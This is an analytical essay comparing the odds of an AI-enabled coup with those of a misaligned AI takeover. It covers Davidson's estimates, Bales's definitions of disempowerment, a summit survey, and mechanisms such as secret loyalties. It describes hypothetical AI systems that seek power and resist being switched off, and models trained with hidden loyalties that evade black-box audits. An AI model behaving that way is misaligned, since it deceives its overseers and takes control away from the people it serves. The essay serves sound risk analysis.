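# Is an AI-Enabled Coup as Likely as a Misaligned AI Takeover?

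## What an AI-enabled coup and a misaligned AI takeover are

In an AI-enabled coup, a person or small group uses advanced AI to seize power over a country illegitimately. In a misaligned AI takeover, AI systems with goals their developers did not intend seize power for themselves. People concerned about AI catastrophes have mostly worried about takeover. In 2025 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford nonprofit Forethought, called the risk of a coup comparable in importance and much more neglected. Importance depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, so the two risks could be comparably important without being equally likely. Whether they are about equally likely depends partly on facts about AI and partly on how the terms are defined, since "coup" and "takeover" can each cover events of very different sizes.

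Neither an AI-enabled coup nor a misaligned AI takeover has happened, so any example has to be hypothetical. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes an army that still has human soldiers but relies heavily on AI for strategic advice. Most personnel use the same AI system because it is better than its rivals. As tension with a foreign adversary rises, some senior officers decide that the civilian government is about to ruin national security. A few of them have clearance for the most advanced hacking tools, which they use to make the system tell everyone in the military, at the same moment, that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. They then occupy the key government buildings, and nobody in the army seriously resists.

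In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales gives the example of a stock-trading system, which helps explain how a takeover could happen. If the system's goal is to say within the next minute whether one particular trade is a good idea, there is little to fear. But if its goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limits on when or how, almost any resource helps, and so does stopping people from switching it off. By Bales's general argument, if systems like this outperform people at most tasks, and people have already put them in charge of armies and much of the economy, pursuing the goal could mean taking control away from humans, without any human having plotted it.

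### Forethought and its report

Forethought is a small non-profit company funded by private donors. According to its *About us* page, it studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Max Dalton, Will MacAskill, Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded it, and its launch post, *Forethought*, dates its start to mid-2024.

The coup report, published in April 2025, is about the seizure of a single country. Davidson and his co-authors consider AI that beats top human experts at skills useful for seizing power (weapons development, strategy, public administration, persuasion and hacking) and that can also do physical work by controlling robots. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier developers, the companies or state projects building the most capable AI systems. Three things would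 let these people seize power without human accomplices. The first is singular loyalty, where AI systems openly obey one leader rather than the law or an institution. The second is secret loyalty, where systems appear neutral but covertly serve one person or group. The third is exclusive access, where a few people can use far more capable AI than anyone who might keep them in check.

Davidson and colleagues think a coup would be considerably easier if there were only one leading AI project, but they also see a serious risk if there are several rivals. The target could be a democracy or an autocracy.

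### The same three steps, with a different middle

Davidson boils each risk down to three steps, and the two lists are nearly identical.

| Step | Misaligned AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

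Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend. The second row therefore looks like a choice between two dangers. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this dilemma for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A misaligned AGI may take over, while an aligned one gives whoever controls it more power than any human can plausibly be trusted with. On this view, every success in alignment research shifts some danger from the left column to the right.

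Both versions of step 2 can be true in the same world, though, because people might fail to align an AI without noticing and attempt a coup with it anyway. Only obvious misalignment would deter them. Davidson and colleagues think such a coup could well succeed for a while, until the AI systems take power for themselves.

The columns also differ in whether they include a motive. The takeover column does, because step 2 excludes misaligned AIs that don't seek power, but the coup column includes only control. Many people might control very powerful AI and never use it against their own government. Davidson and colleagues explicitly make no claims about how common this kind of power-seeking is. They add that the plausible cases start with someone who wants much less than a whole country, and that many plotters might be opportunists who act only once they have the chance. Both points make it easier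 to see how someone in control could come to have the motive. Still, the coup step comparable to "misaligned and seeks power" is "a small group controls the AI and is willing to seize power with it", which can't be more likely than control alone.

Estimating the probability of chains like these requires conditional probability, the chance of one event given that another has or has not happened. Suppose snow falls on 10 of 100 winter days, and an airport closes on 3 of those 10 days and on 1 of the other 90. The chance that it closes on a day picked at random is 4 in 100, or 4%. Given snow, the chance is 3 in 10, or 30%. Given no snow, it is 1 in 90, or about 1%. The 30% and the 4% are compatible because only the 30% assumes snow.

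The chance of a whole chain is the product of its steps, each one conditional on the steps before it. Write S for superhuman AI, M for an AI that is misaligned and seeks power, and C for a small group that controls the AI and is willing to use it for a coup. Then:

- chance of takeover = P(S) × P(M given S) × P(the AI succeeds, given S and M)
- chance of coup = P(S) × P(C given S) × P(the group succeeds, given S and C)

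P(S) appears in both lines, so dividing the first by the second cancels it. People who disagree about whether or how soon superhuman AI will arrive can therefore still agree about which outcome is more likely.

But S cancels only if it means the same thing in both lines, by the same date. A president who wants AI to win elections and find legal loopholes may need much less capable AI than would be needed to overpower humanity. AI timelines, the estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability, vary widely with the level chosen. In a 2023 survey of AI experts that Davidson and colleagues cite, the median date for AGI ranged from 2047 to 2116 depending on how the question defined it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that estimates have since fallen quickly. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a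 few think it is already here. Any figure for the probability of a coup or a takeover "within 30 years" depends on one of these timelines.

### Military coups, executive coups and private armies

In a military coup, part of the armed forces seizes the government abruptly and illegally. In Chile, for example, the military overthrew President Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973 and ended 46 years of democratic rule, only six months after his coalition had increased its vote to 44 percent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses this coup as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover, because an established system quickly lost control to a hostile force and couldn't easily regain it. The analogy fits reasonably well on speed, but it leaves out the harder problem of how an AI would gain the force needed to take over, since Chile's generals already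 had an army.

But plotters don't need most of the army. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains that a military coup works by changing what soldiers expect of one another. Soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and to be on the winning side. If a tenth of the forces storm the right buildings and announce victory on the radio, and no one contradicts them, the rest may fall in line even if they would have preferred the old government, because they can't safely find out that their comrades feel the same. The fictional officers with the hacked adviser are using the same tactic.

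An executive coup happens when a sitting leader removes the checks on their power until none is left. Davidson's best example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century and was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. Such a coup is hard to date, and two forecasters watching the same decline can disagree about whether it has happened. In the AI version that Davidson and colleagues imagine, a head of state puts all frontier AI development under a new agency and keeps the best systems for himself. He uses them to win landslides, monitor the population and prosecute selected opponents. He stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature, and nobody can stop him.

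Some AI-enabled coups fit neither type. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Davidson listed armed uprisings as another historical route to power, and one of the Forethought scenarios more closely resembles an uprising. In it, a company's AI automates its whole workforce, then builds a vast base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive has the robots manufacture a swarm of tiny drones to neutralise key officials. He uses AI to seize the country illegitimately, though he is neither a general nor a president.

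### One country or the world, and for how long

Human takeover is the broader term for a person or small group gaining lasting control of a country or the world through AI. A coup in one country could be the first stage of such a takeover. Davidson and colleagues worry that whoever seizes the country with the best AI could then dominate other countries by stopping them from developing powerful AI, by inventing decisive weapons, or by growing faster for long enough.

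The growth route depends on arithmetic that MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Suppose two countries follow the same growth curve, with one a year ahead. If growth speeds up, the follower's economy shrinks relative to the leader's, even if the follower makes no mistakes and stays only a year behind. When output doubles every year, the leader's economy is twice the size of the follower's. Once output doubles every six months, it is about four times the size, and at three months it is about sixteen times.

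Writers on AI takeover usually mean that humanity as a whole loses control. A coup in the United States is a smaller event, and smaller events are generally easier to bring about. The claim that such a coup is as likely as a worldwide AI takeover is therefore weaker than the claim that a worldwide *human* takeover is as likely. Anthropic, a frontier developer, considers both kinds of takeover at a global scale in the principles it wrote for its Claude models, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reprints in part. The company lists a global takeover among the most catastrophic outcomes, whether by AIs with goals contrary to humanity's or by a group of humans using AI, including its own staff.

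Duration also matters, because concentrated power may not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that anyone predicting permanent disempowerment should explain why the usual means of correction, which have often worked in the past, would fail. Davidson mentions a military coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually handed power back because discontent was widespread and the country couldn't function without the discontented people. He replies that sufficiently capable AI could replace those people. Even so, Davidson and colleagues accept that a ruler of one state might face outside powers strong enough to prevent permanent rule, though a ruler of the whole world would face no such powers.

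### What has to happen before it counts as a takeover

An AI takeover is harder to define than a coup, and Bales's paper is mostly about why. Much of the literature argues that AI systems could gain vast power, but Bales objects that this doesn't by itself mean anyone else would lose power. He separates power-to, the capacity to do things, from power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who gets rich by curing cancer gains power-to and leaves everyone else better off. The standard argument is that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with goals will tend to seek it. This argument is about power-to, so it needs more premises to show that humans would be disempowered.

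Bales then distinguishes three losses humans could suffer. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build decent lives for themselves. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes. These losses can occur separately. In one of his cases, humans keep most of Earth and live well on it, while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy. Humanity is then largely disenfranchised, though hardly anyone's daily life has suffered.

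The probability of a takeover depends heavily on which of these definitions is used. If the mere *ability* to dominate people is enough, a takeover follows almost automatically once very capable systems with no concern for human welfare run the armies and the economy, even if they never use that ability. If a takeover requires large-scale disenfranchisement, the systems must also have what Bales calls broadly-scoped goals, ones that stretch over long times and large scales, like the trading system's unlimited pursuit of money. To disenfranchise people by controlling them, the systems must be strong enough to overpower humans but weak enough to still need human labour or fear human resistance. Force must also work better for them than trade. Systems that instead take the resources people live on don't have to meet those last two conditions, but they need even more extreme goals. Bales grants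 that the case for disempowerment is fairly strong if one accepts the boldest assumptions about AI, but he thinks the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative. He also assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek power and get it, so an estimate of the odds of a takeover must also include how likely that is.

Disenfranchisement is the sense of "takeover" that best separates it from a coup. By Bales's definition, it leaves no human with influence, not even a single dictator. If a country's ruler gives the orders and loyal AI systems carry them out, the country has had an AI-enabled coup. If the AI systems make the decisions and the ruler only believes he is in charge, it has had a takeover, or at least the start of one. Outside observers could be unable to tell the two apart for years.

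## The claim that the two are about equally likely, and its numbers

The clearest statement that the two risks are about equally likely comes from a short exchange on AXRP on 7 August 2025. The host, Daniel Filan, asked Davidson how likely he thought an AI-enabled coup in the United States was. Davidson said that if he had to pick a number it would be 10%, "but it's very made up". He gave roughly the same probability for AI takeover.

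When Filan asked him to explain the figure, Davidson went through the steps a coup would need, and about three minutes later he had started to doubt his answer. He reasoned that a coup could come through an AI company or through the president, so maybe he should add the probabilities of the two routes and give a higher figure. He didn't name a new figure or say whether his figure for AI takeover should also rise. Taken literally, his answer was that the risks are similar, but he then leaned towards a coup being more likely.

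### The July interview

Three weeks earlier, Davidson had given the same 10% on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, in *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025). The Cognitive Revolution podcast republished the conversation with a transcript as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. Its host, Nathan Labenz, sums up Davidson's view as roughly a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years, compared with perhaps 2% without AI.

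Davidson's own words were looser than that. The interviewer, Gus Docker, suggested 30 years as an example period, and Davidson guessed "10% or something". For existing political trends without AI, he guessed "maybe around 2% or something". He also said he was thinking about the United States. Labenz's summary omits this, so anyone who reads only the summary could easily mistake the 10% for a worldwide figure.

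It isn't clear whether the 10% estimate for a coup includes the 2% baseline. If it covers every kind of coup, AI adds about eight percentage points. A misaligned AI takeover can't happen without AI, so AI accounts for that entire 10%. A comparison of what AI adds in each case should therefore arguably use 8% for a coup and 10% for a misaligned takeover. The two-point difference is too small to matter when the guesses are this rough, but in a country where ordinary coups are common, subtracting the baseline could remove most of the coup estimate.

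Docker then asked about the next five years. Davidson called that a tough question and gave no number. He said he sees a risk on that timescale only because AI might soon automate AI research and so improve very quickly. He expects the risk to emerge and be resolved, one way or the other, over a period of about four years, but he doesn't know when that period will start. Dividing his 30-year estimate of 10% by six, which gives a little under 2%, is therefore a poor way to get a five-year figure, because it spreads the risk evenly over the 30 years.

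### One country on one side, no stated place on the other

Davidson's four figures from that summer cover different things.

| Event | Place | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup (July) | United States | 30 years | 10% |
| Coup on existing trends, ignoring AI (July) | United States | 30 years | 2% |
| AI-enabled coup (August) | United States | none given | 10% |
| AI takeover (August) | none given | none given | 10% |

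The claim of equal likelihood compares the estimates in the last two rows. Neither estimate has a stated time frame. Perhaps Davidson had the same 30 years in mind in August, but he didn't say so. Only the coup estimate is for a particular place.

There are several ways to compare the two on the same basis, and they give different answers. One is to consider only the United States, assuming the takeover figure refers to the whole world. An AI that took over the world would also have taken over the United States, and an AI might take over the United States but go no further. The chance that AI takes over at least the United States is therefore 10% or more, so a coup there is at most equally likely.

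To compare worldwide outcomes instead, we would also need the probability that a US coup would grow into control of the world, which Davidson has not given. If it were one in two, his 10% would become 5%, and coups that began elsewhere would have to add another 5 percentage points for human takeover to be as likely as AI takeover. In the April 2025 post about their report, Davidson and colleagues say the best strategy for someone who wanted to control the world might well be to take the United States first, or whichever country leads on superhuman AI. If so, coups in other countries probably wouldn't add much of those 5 points.

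But the chance of an AI-enabled coup happening *somewhere* should be much higher than 10%. Davidson told AXRP that China and Russia are at very large risk of an executive coup, because their leaders already have most of the power they would need. He granted that in China people might see it less as a coup than as cementing the existing system. Even if the risk were only 10% in each of three countries, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one coup would be 27%, which would make a coup somewhere much more likely than AI takeover.

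The same set of beliefs can make a coup less likely than a takeover, about as likely, or much more likely, depending on which kinds of coup and takeover we compare. "About 10% each" is a fair summary of what Davidson said, but it isn't a like-for-like comparison, and he never presented it as one.

### Importance is a separate claim

The better-known claim, that the two risks are comparable in importance, is older and contains no probability. Davidson and colleagues posted it on 16 April 2025, when their report came out.

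Since importance also depends on how bad each outcome would be, the April claim is consistent with many probabilities. If a human takeover would be as bad as an AI takeover, the two are equally important when they are equally likely. If it would be a tenth as bad, it would have to be ten times as likely to matter as much. If AI takeover had a 10% chance, a human takeover would then have to be certain, which is implausible. If a human takeover would be worse, it could be less likely and still matter as much.

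Davidson takes that last possibility seriously in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, where he compares what we know about the values of each kind of ruler. Most humans like happiness, games, love and friendship, so a randomly chosen person is unlikely to want something entirely alien, though some people do want awful things. Davidson expects future AI systems to have better values, by human standards, than the average person, but he is far less sure about AI values than human ones. He thinks a human or AI that seizes power probably has much worse values than he would otherwise expect, because decent people and decent AIs mostly don't seize power.

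He also thinks the case for working on coups would be strong even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on them. This argument is about where an extra researcher would do the most good. It would hold even if coups were considerably less likely than AI takeover, so the April post isn't evidence about the odds.

### Guesses of 2% to 20% for a chief executive

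In October 2025 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI 2027 scenario, published Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a story in which a chief executive secretly makes his company's AI systems loyal to him. With it, the team published its guesses for the probability that a CEO uses AI to become dictator, assuming an AI takeover doesn't happen first. The guesses ranged from 2% to 20%.

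Kastner's event is in some ways narrower than Davidson's, since it leaves out presidents, generals and groups. The team says the probability is higher if it counts a cabal of several people. But the event is also much larger in scale, because Kastner has in mind what is in effect a world dictator, while Davidson was talking about one country. That makes it the better match for a worldwide AI takeover.

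Kastner's story depends on four strong assumptions: developers can give AIs the goals they intend, nobody can reliably check what goals an AI has, one company is far ahead, and its CEO is hungry for power. These assumptions are not a reason to discount the 2% to 20% guesses further. The guesses are conditional only on there being no AI takeover, so they should already allow for the chance that the CEO is decent or that a rival is close behind.

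The condition does mean that nobody can put 2% to 20% straight next to a probability of AI takeover. The guesses apply only to the futures where AI takeover doesn't happen, so we have to scale them down by the share of futures that this leaves. Write p for the chance of AI takeover and c for the guess. The chance of avoiding AI takeover is 1 − p, so the overall chance of a CEO dictatorship is

c × (1 − p).

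The two risks are equally likely when c × (1 − p) = p, which rearranges to c = p/(1 − p).

| Chance of AI takeover (p) | CEO dictator, lowest guess (c = 2%) | CEO dictator, highest guess (c = 20%) | Guess needed for equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8% | 18% | 11% |
| 35% | 1.3% | 13% | 54% |
| 50% | 1% | 10% | 100% |

Davidson puts the chance of AI takeover at 10%. In 2026, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put it at 35% over the next ten years. The AI Futures Project's range for a coup extends both above and below Davidson's figure, so on his estimate a coup could be either more or less likely than a takeover. Even the highest guess for a coup is far below Shlegeris's figure, which would make a takeover much more likely.

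With the team's most pessimistic guess about CEOs, a c of 20%, the formula gives equal odds only when the chance of AI takeover is about 17%. Above that, AI takeover is more likely even on this guess. If the chance of AI takeover is above 50%, no value of c can make the two equal, because the remaining outcomes, including those with a human dictator, total less than 50%.

Adding presidents, generals and cabals would raise c, possibly by a lot. If it doubled the top guess to 40%, someone who puts the chance of AI takeover at 35% would put the overall chance of a human dictator at 26%, which is closer to 35% but still lower.

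I would be wary of pushing this arithmetic much further, for two reasons.

The team members presumably had their own values of p in mind when they guessed, so combining their c with someone else's p mixes different people's beliefs. The formula also assigns each future to only one category. If a CEO seizes power and his AI systems later take it from him, that counts as an AI takeover and is excluded from c, even though people would have lived under his dictatorship first.

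### People who compared the risks without a number

Labenz goes further than Davidson. Introducing the interview on Cognitive Revolution, he says that people using AI to consolidate power seems "almost strictly more likely, at least in the near term" than AI systems taking over on their own. He points to the long record of humans using new technology to concentrate power. That record is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but "strictly" is too strong. It implies that a human power grab accompanies every AI takeover and sometimes happens without one, but an AI takeover doesn't require any human to attempt a coup. His qualification about the near term is easier to defend, since Davidson thinks fairly limited AI could already speed up the erosion of a democracy or make a military coup easier.

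Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors on the coup report, gives no overall probability in *Extreme power concentration*, her profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours. She calls some of the mechanisms that could concentrate power "decently likely", such as AI replacing human workers, or one developer gaining a big lead because its AI improves itself. She thinks extreme concentration is likely enough to be very concerning but far from guaranteed, which could mean almost anything between 5% and 60%.

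Hadshar considers yet another event, in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. She points out that a successful coup wouldn't by itself amount to that, since not even the most powerful government makes all those decisions today. Power could also become that concentrated without a coup, if a company became richer than everyone else put together. 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world but puts power-seeking AI takeover at the top of its list. Because the list ranks priorities, it doesn't show which outcome Hadshar thinks is more likely. She also warns that human and AI concentration of power are hard to separate, and that many scenarios will involve some of both.

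The forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* is more doubtful (longtermists are people who give great weight to effects on the far future). It lists reasons to worry more about human power grabs than before. The US federal government seems unusually opposed to AI safety legislation and less respectful of the separation of powers. AI progress may also be slow enough for ambitious people to see the value of controlling it, but too fast for governments to react. The writer accepts these as solid reasons to shift some effort towards preventing human power concentration, but still isn't sure that the two risks are "in the same ballpark".

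In a reply to the post, Will MacAskill put the chance of an event by 2100 that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation at over 50%, but he didn't divide this between human and AI takeover. He also estimated that the communities worried about AI put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, into AI safety as into preventing extreme human power concentration. He thinks part of the recent shift in attention is a correction to this ratio.

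### What the summit survey measured

The largest set of opinions comes from a February 2026 survey, taken before the Summit on Existential Security. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs this small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The organisers published the answers of the 59 respondents who agreed to share them.

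They asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

The respondents' 25% can't be converted into a probability of human takeover, or into a clean probability of AI takeover. The question doesn't mention AI, and one respondent said that most of their probability came from the effects of technological advancement, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. It's even less clear whether human takeover counts. If one person ruled the world forever, nearly all of humanity would be permanently disempowered, but humans would still be in charge. Some respondents may have counted that and others may not have. One counted only futures where humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived.

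The organisers also asked whether people tackling existential risks should put more or fewer resources into various problems, "on the current margin". Respondents answered on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover got the strongest support of any category, with a mean of +0.78. Of the 59 respondents, 43 (73%) wanted more or much more effort on it. Misaligned AI takeover got a mean of −0.14, and this slight lean towards fewer resources came almost entirely from people who expect AGI later.

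This question was about resources, and a person can want more spent on the less likely of two dangers. If AI takeover gets 30 times as much work as human takeover, which is MacAskill's ratio, someone who thought AI takeover was five times as likely could still reasonably want the next researcher to work on human takeover. Some respondents gave reasons that had nothing to do with relative likelihood. One thought all the issues deserved much more support and said their answers mainly reflected which ones were most neglected. Another rated human takeover higher partly because politicians and the public might find it easier to understand.

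MacAskill ran a separate survey at the same summit, and it has the same limitation. He asked people to rank causes by where they would send a highly capable person who could work on anything. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned power-seeking AI came second. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill attached "massive caveats" about the sample's size and likely bias.

When the organisers published their survey, a critic objected sharply that they had picked attendees partly for sharing a particular cluster of views, and that prominent people in that cluster had promoted human takeover as a priority in memos on the summit's reading list. In the critic's account, the organisers then polled these attendees and announced that leaders in the field agreed. The critic guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

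An organiser conceded that the event selected for people focused on existential risk, that some talks and popular memos emphasised human takeover, and that some people answered after reading the memos. But the organisers had promoted particular memos only at the start, and then ordered them by attendees' votes. Some of the memos they had highlighted did worse than others. The organiser also thought that many people had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, but admitted to not having the full data.

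The reply is reasonable about the memos, but it does little to address how respondents were selected. Even if every respondent had answered before reading the memos, the organisers would still have been polling people they had chosen. Other commenters noted that people who think AI is far off, or not very dangerous, are unlikely to attend such a summit. That probably pushes the 25% up. Its effect on a comparison between human and AI takeover is harder to guess, since people who dismiss one often dismiss the other.

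The critic also made a smaller point that helps explain the −0.14. Some respondents may have imagined a growing budget and voted for more money for nearly everything. Others may have imagined a fixed budget, in which extra money for human takeover would have to come from other problems, most obviously the one that already gets the most. A slightly negative score is therefore compatible with believing that AI takeover is the greater danger.

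### Whether numbers this soft can be compared

Davidson called his own figure very made up, so comparing two such figures may not mean anything. Nobody can check the estimates against a record. Ten percent is also the kind of round number people use to mean "unlikely, but I'd worry about it". If Davidson used it that way for both risks, the matching figures may show only that he is about equally uneasy about them.

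A decent reply is that people are often better at comparing things than at measuring them. Someone who has no idea what two suitcases weigh can still lift both and say which is heavier. Doubt about whether anyone will build superhuman AI also affects both estimates equally, so it doesn't change how they compare. Suppose Davidson can't decide whether the chance of superhuman AI is 40% or 80%, but gives a coup and a misaligned takeover a 25% chance each if it is built. Then both are at 10% or both are at 20%.

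But this only deals with the shared part. Whether AI systems end up misaligned and seeking power depends mostly on training methods, while whether someone who controls them would attempt a coup depends mostly on people and institutions, so a mistake about one needn't come with a matching mistake about the other. If each 10% could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, one risk could be about 3% and the other 30%, and nobody could tell from the estimates which was which. Figures this rough can support the claim that neither risk is negligible, but they can't show that the two are equal or rank them.

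Dropping the numbers wouldn't help. A funder with money to divide has to compare the two risks somehow, and people can agree on words like "comparable" and "decently likely" while meaning very different things. The members of the AI Futures Project work together and share a detailed picture of how AI might develop, yet their highest guess at the probability of the same event was ten times their lowest. Had they all just said "a CEO takeover is plausible", readers wouldn't have known how much they disagreed.

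Some estimates of the contributing factors are easier to check. Hadshar cites a forecast from the forecasting site Metaculus of a 30% chance that a G20 country fields a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. That question has a deadline, a list of countries and a fairly clear test, so people can check the result in 2030. Davidson's July figure for a coup covers a particular country and period, though it could still be hard to tell whether a slow executive coup had happened. His figure for AI takeover has no place, deadline or test.

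## How control of AI could let a small group seize power

Coups have always required many people to cooperate. A general needs soldiers to occupy the ministries, a president who wants to rule alone needs officials to carry out dubious orders, and both need most of the country to keep working afterwards. Any of these people can refuse. In October 1973, Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than obey. A third official carried out the order the same evening, but the two departures helped turn the firing into a national scandal. Davidson and colleagues think that even dictators depend on this sort of cooperation, and that sufficiently advanced AI could end that dependence.

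### Replacing people instead of assisting them

Suppose a president wants to prosecute his opponents on flimsy grounds and needs 100 prosecutors. If AI makes each prosecutor twice as productive, he needs only 50, and 50 willing people are easier to find than 100. But he still has to find them and keep them loyal, and any of them could talk to a reporter. If AI does the whole job, he needs no prosecutors, so it no longer matters whether they approve.

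Needing supporters also limits what a leader can ask for. Davidson told AXRP that people who dismantle a democracy today usually can't be brazen about it, because they need an ideology and justifications for their supporters to rally behind. A leader with an AI workforce could do without these. After the coup, strikes would be much less effective, and the new ruler could replace even his closest allies. Allies who foresee this have a reason to refuse to help build such a system.

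Ordinary citizens would lose bargaining power too. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a country's competitiveness would no longer depend on an empowered and healthy population. He and his co-authors compare this to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments funded by oil or minerals to become less accountable than those funded by taxes on their citizens. A government that could fund itself by taxing AI companies might also become less accountable.

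Whether a small group could replace so many people depends partly on how many copies of an AI system it could run. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest AI company could have about 10²³ operations per second of computing power by 2030. Estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI systems were as efficient as brains, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies, each working around the clock. Even the low end would match the workforce of a very large civil service. But these copies would only supply thinking. Replacing soldiers also takes robots, and building robots that can match people at every physical task still requires a lot of technical progress and many factories.

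A plotter wouldn't have to replace everyone. Davidson thinks it would be enough if 10% of a military's AI systems were loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

### Singular loyalty

Singular loyalty is most useful to people who already lead an institution, such as a head of state, a senior officer or the chief executive of an AI company. They can ask for it openly. For example, a commander-in-chief can argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief. Singular loyalty could enable a coup by replacing subordinates who might refuse orders, but only if the AI can do the work of staff or soldiers unaided, the institution uses it widely, and the AI puts the leader's orders above the law when the two conflict.

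Davidson and his co-authors expect strong pressure to make AI systems follow the law, especially in armies, and don't expect the systems to be slavishly obedient by default. But they worry that this pressure could fail in undramatic ways. In one of their examples, a military trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. In another, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that carries out any legal instruction, because managers have argued that giving it stricter ethical limits would hurt productivity. Many steps towards a coup could be legal, particularly those that no legislature has had to think about.

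Better rules would be hard to write. They would have to specify how much legal risk an AI system should accept, and whom it should obey when the courts and the president disagree about what the law is. The system may also know much less about the situation than a human soldier would, so a leader could mislead it with false news. In a war or a pandemic, there would be less time to debate these problems.

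Even so, a leader who has won all these arguments may not know whether the robots will obey an order to carry out a coup. An army is unlikely to buy robots that their makers trained to take part in coups. More probably it will buy robots that have never encountered such an order, and the leader could go to prison if he misjudges how they'll respond. If most of the robots run the same software, they may all obey or all refuse, so he couldn't gauge his support by winning over one battalion at a time.

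Openness also gives opponents time to object before anyone deploys the systems. Some leaders might accept limits willingly, because their successors will inherit the same systems. Washington and most of the presidents after him declined to seek a third term, which is some evidence that leaders will limit their own power.

### Secret loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* uses "principal" to mean whoever a secretly loyal AI system serves, which could be a foreign state or a company executive. Davidson and colleagues worry most about executives at a leading AI developer, though they also mention government officials and senior employees.

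Secret loyalty is technically much harder to achieve than singular loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* classifies secret loyalties by the range of conditions in which they show up and by how far the AI's actions are fixed in advance. Nobody can script a coup years ahead, so a system that helps with one would have to serve its principal flexibly in situations that no one foresaw. A single hidden bad behaviour triggered by a particular input wouldn't be enough. The system would also have to pass every test and transfer its loyalty to the systems it helps to design.

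If all that worked, institutions would lose their ability to vet what they buy. An army can turn down robots that openly answer to a chief executive, but only if it notices the loyalty. The loyalty could also begin well before the army is involved, if an executive first had his company's internal AI systems made loyal to him and those systems later designed the ones the army buys.

In April 2025 Davidson and his co-authors described the deception that developers could train into AI as basic and easy to discover. Later evidence is more worrying. *AIs with Secret Loyalties*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that simple secret loyalties can already be trained into openly available models so that they evade black-box audits, where the auditor can only question the model and read its answers. It also mentions a widely used model that systematically consulted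 one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, a crude sort of loyalty that outsiders spotted. Neither example comes close to an AI that could plan a coup and conceal the plan for years.

Giving an AI a secret loyalty requires somebody to commit a crime, a weakness that misalignment lacks. *AI Integrity* (2026) compares what different actors risk if caught tampering with an AI system. A company insider faces criminal prosecution, while a misaligned AI faces retraining, modification or decommissioning. An executive who is caught once probably won't get another chance, but a company that retrains a misaligned AI may end up with another one.

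*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* makes a similar point, that defenders need to catch a loyalty only once per principal, and gives several other reasons why secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than misalignment. There are few plausible principals. Different companies' systems are also unlikely to be loyal to the same person, so one company's AI can check another's. These advantages are real, but they depend on having a capable and independent checker. If one company is far ahead, outside auditors may have weaker AI than the system they are examining, or too little access to it.

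Davidson also thinks that secret loyalties will probably become feasible before an AI could hide goals of its own. A misaligned AI would have to work out by itself how to pass all the tests, with little chance to practice, whereas a company could set a million AI researchers to work on getting a secret loyalty past them. So although a secret loyalty may be easier to catch than a misaligned AI's plan, it may also be easier to create.

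### Exclusive access

Exclusive access to powerful AI removes a check on bad actors, because other people could otherwise use the same AI to stop them. This matters if the AI is far better than anyone else's at something that decides struggles for power, such as hacking, weapons design or political strategy, and if that lead lasts long enough to exploit. Company executives and senior officials are best placed to exploit it.

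Access to the best AI models could narrow if the number of leading developers falls. This could happen because training those models keeps getting more expensive, because governments merge projects for security reasons, or because one developer's AI starts to speed up that developer's research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, software improvements alone will produce as much progress as the previous three years did. A rival four months behind would then face something like the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

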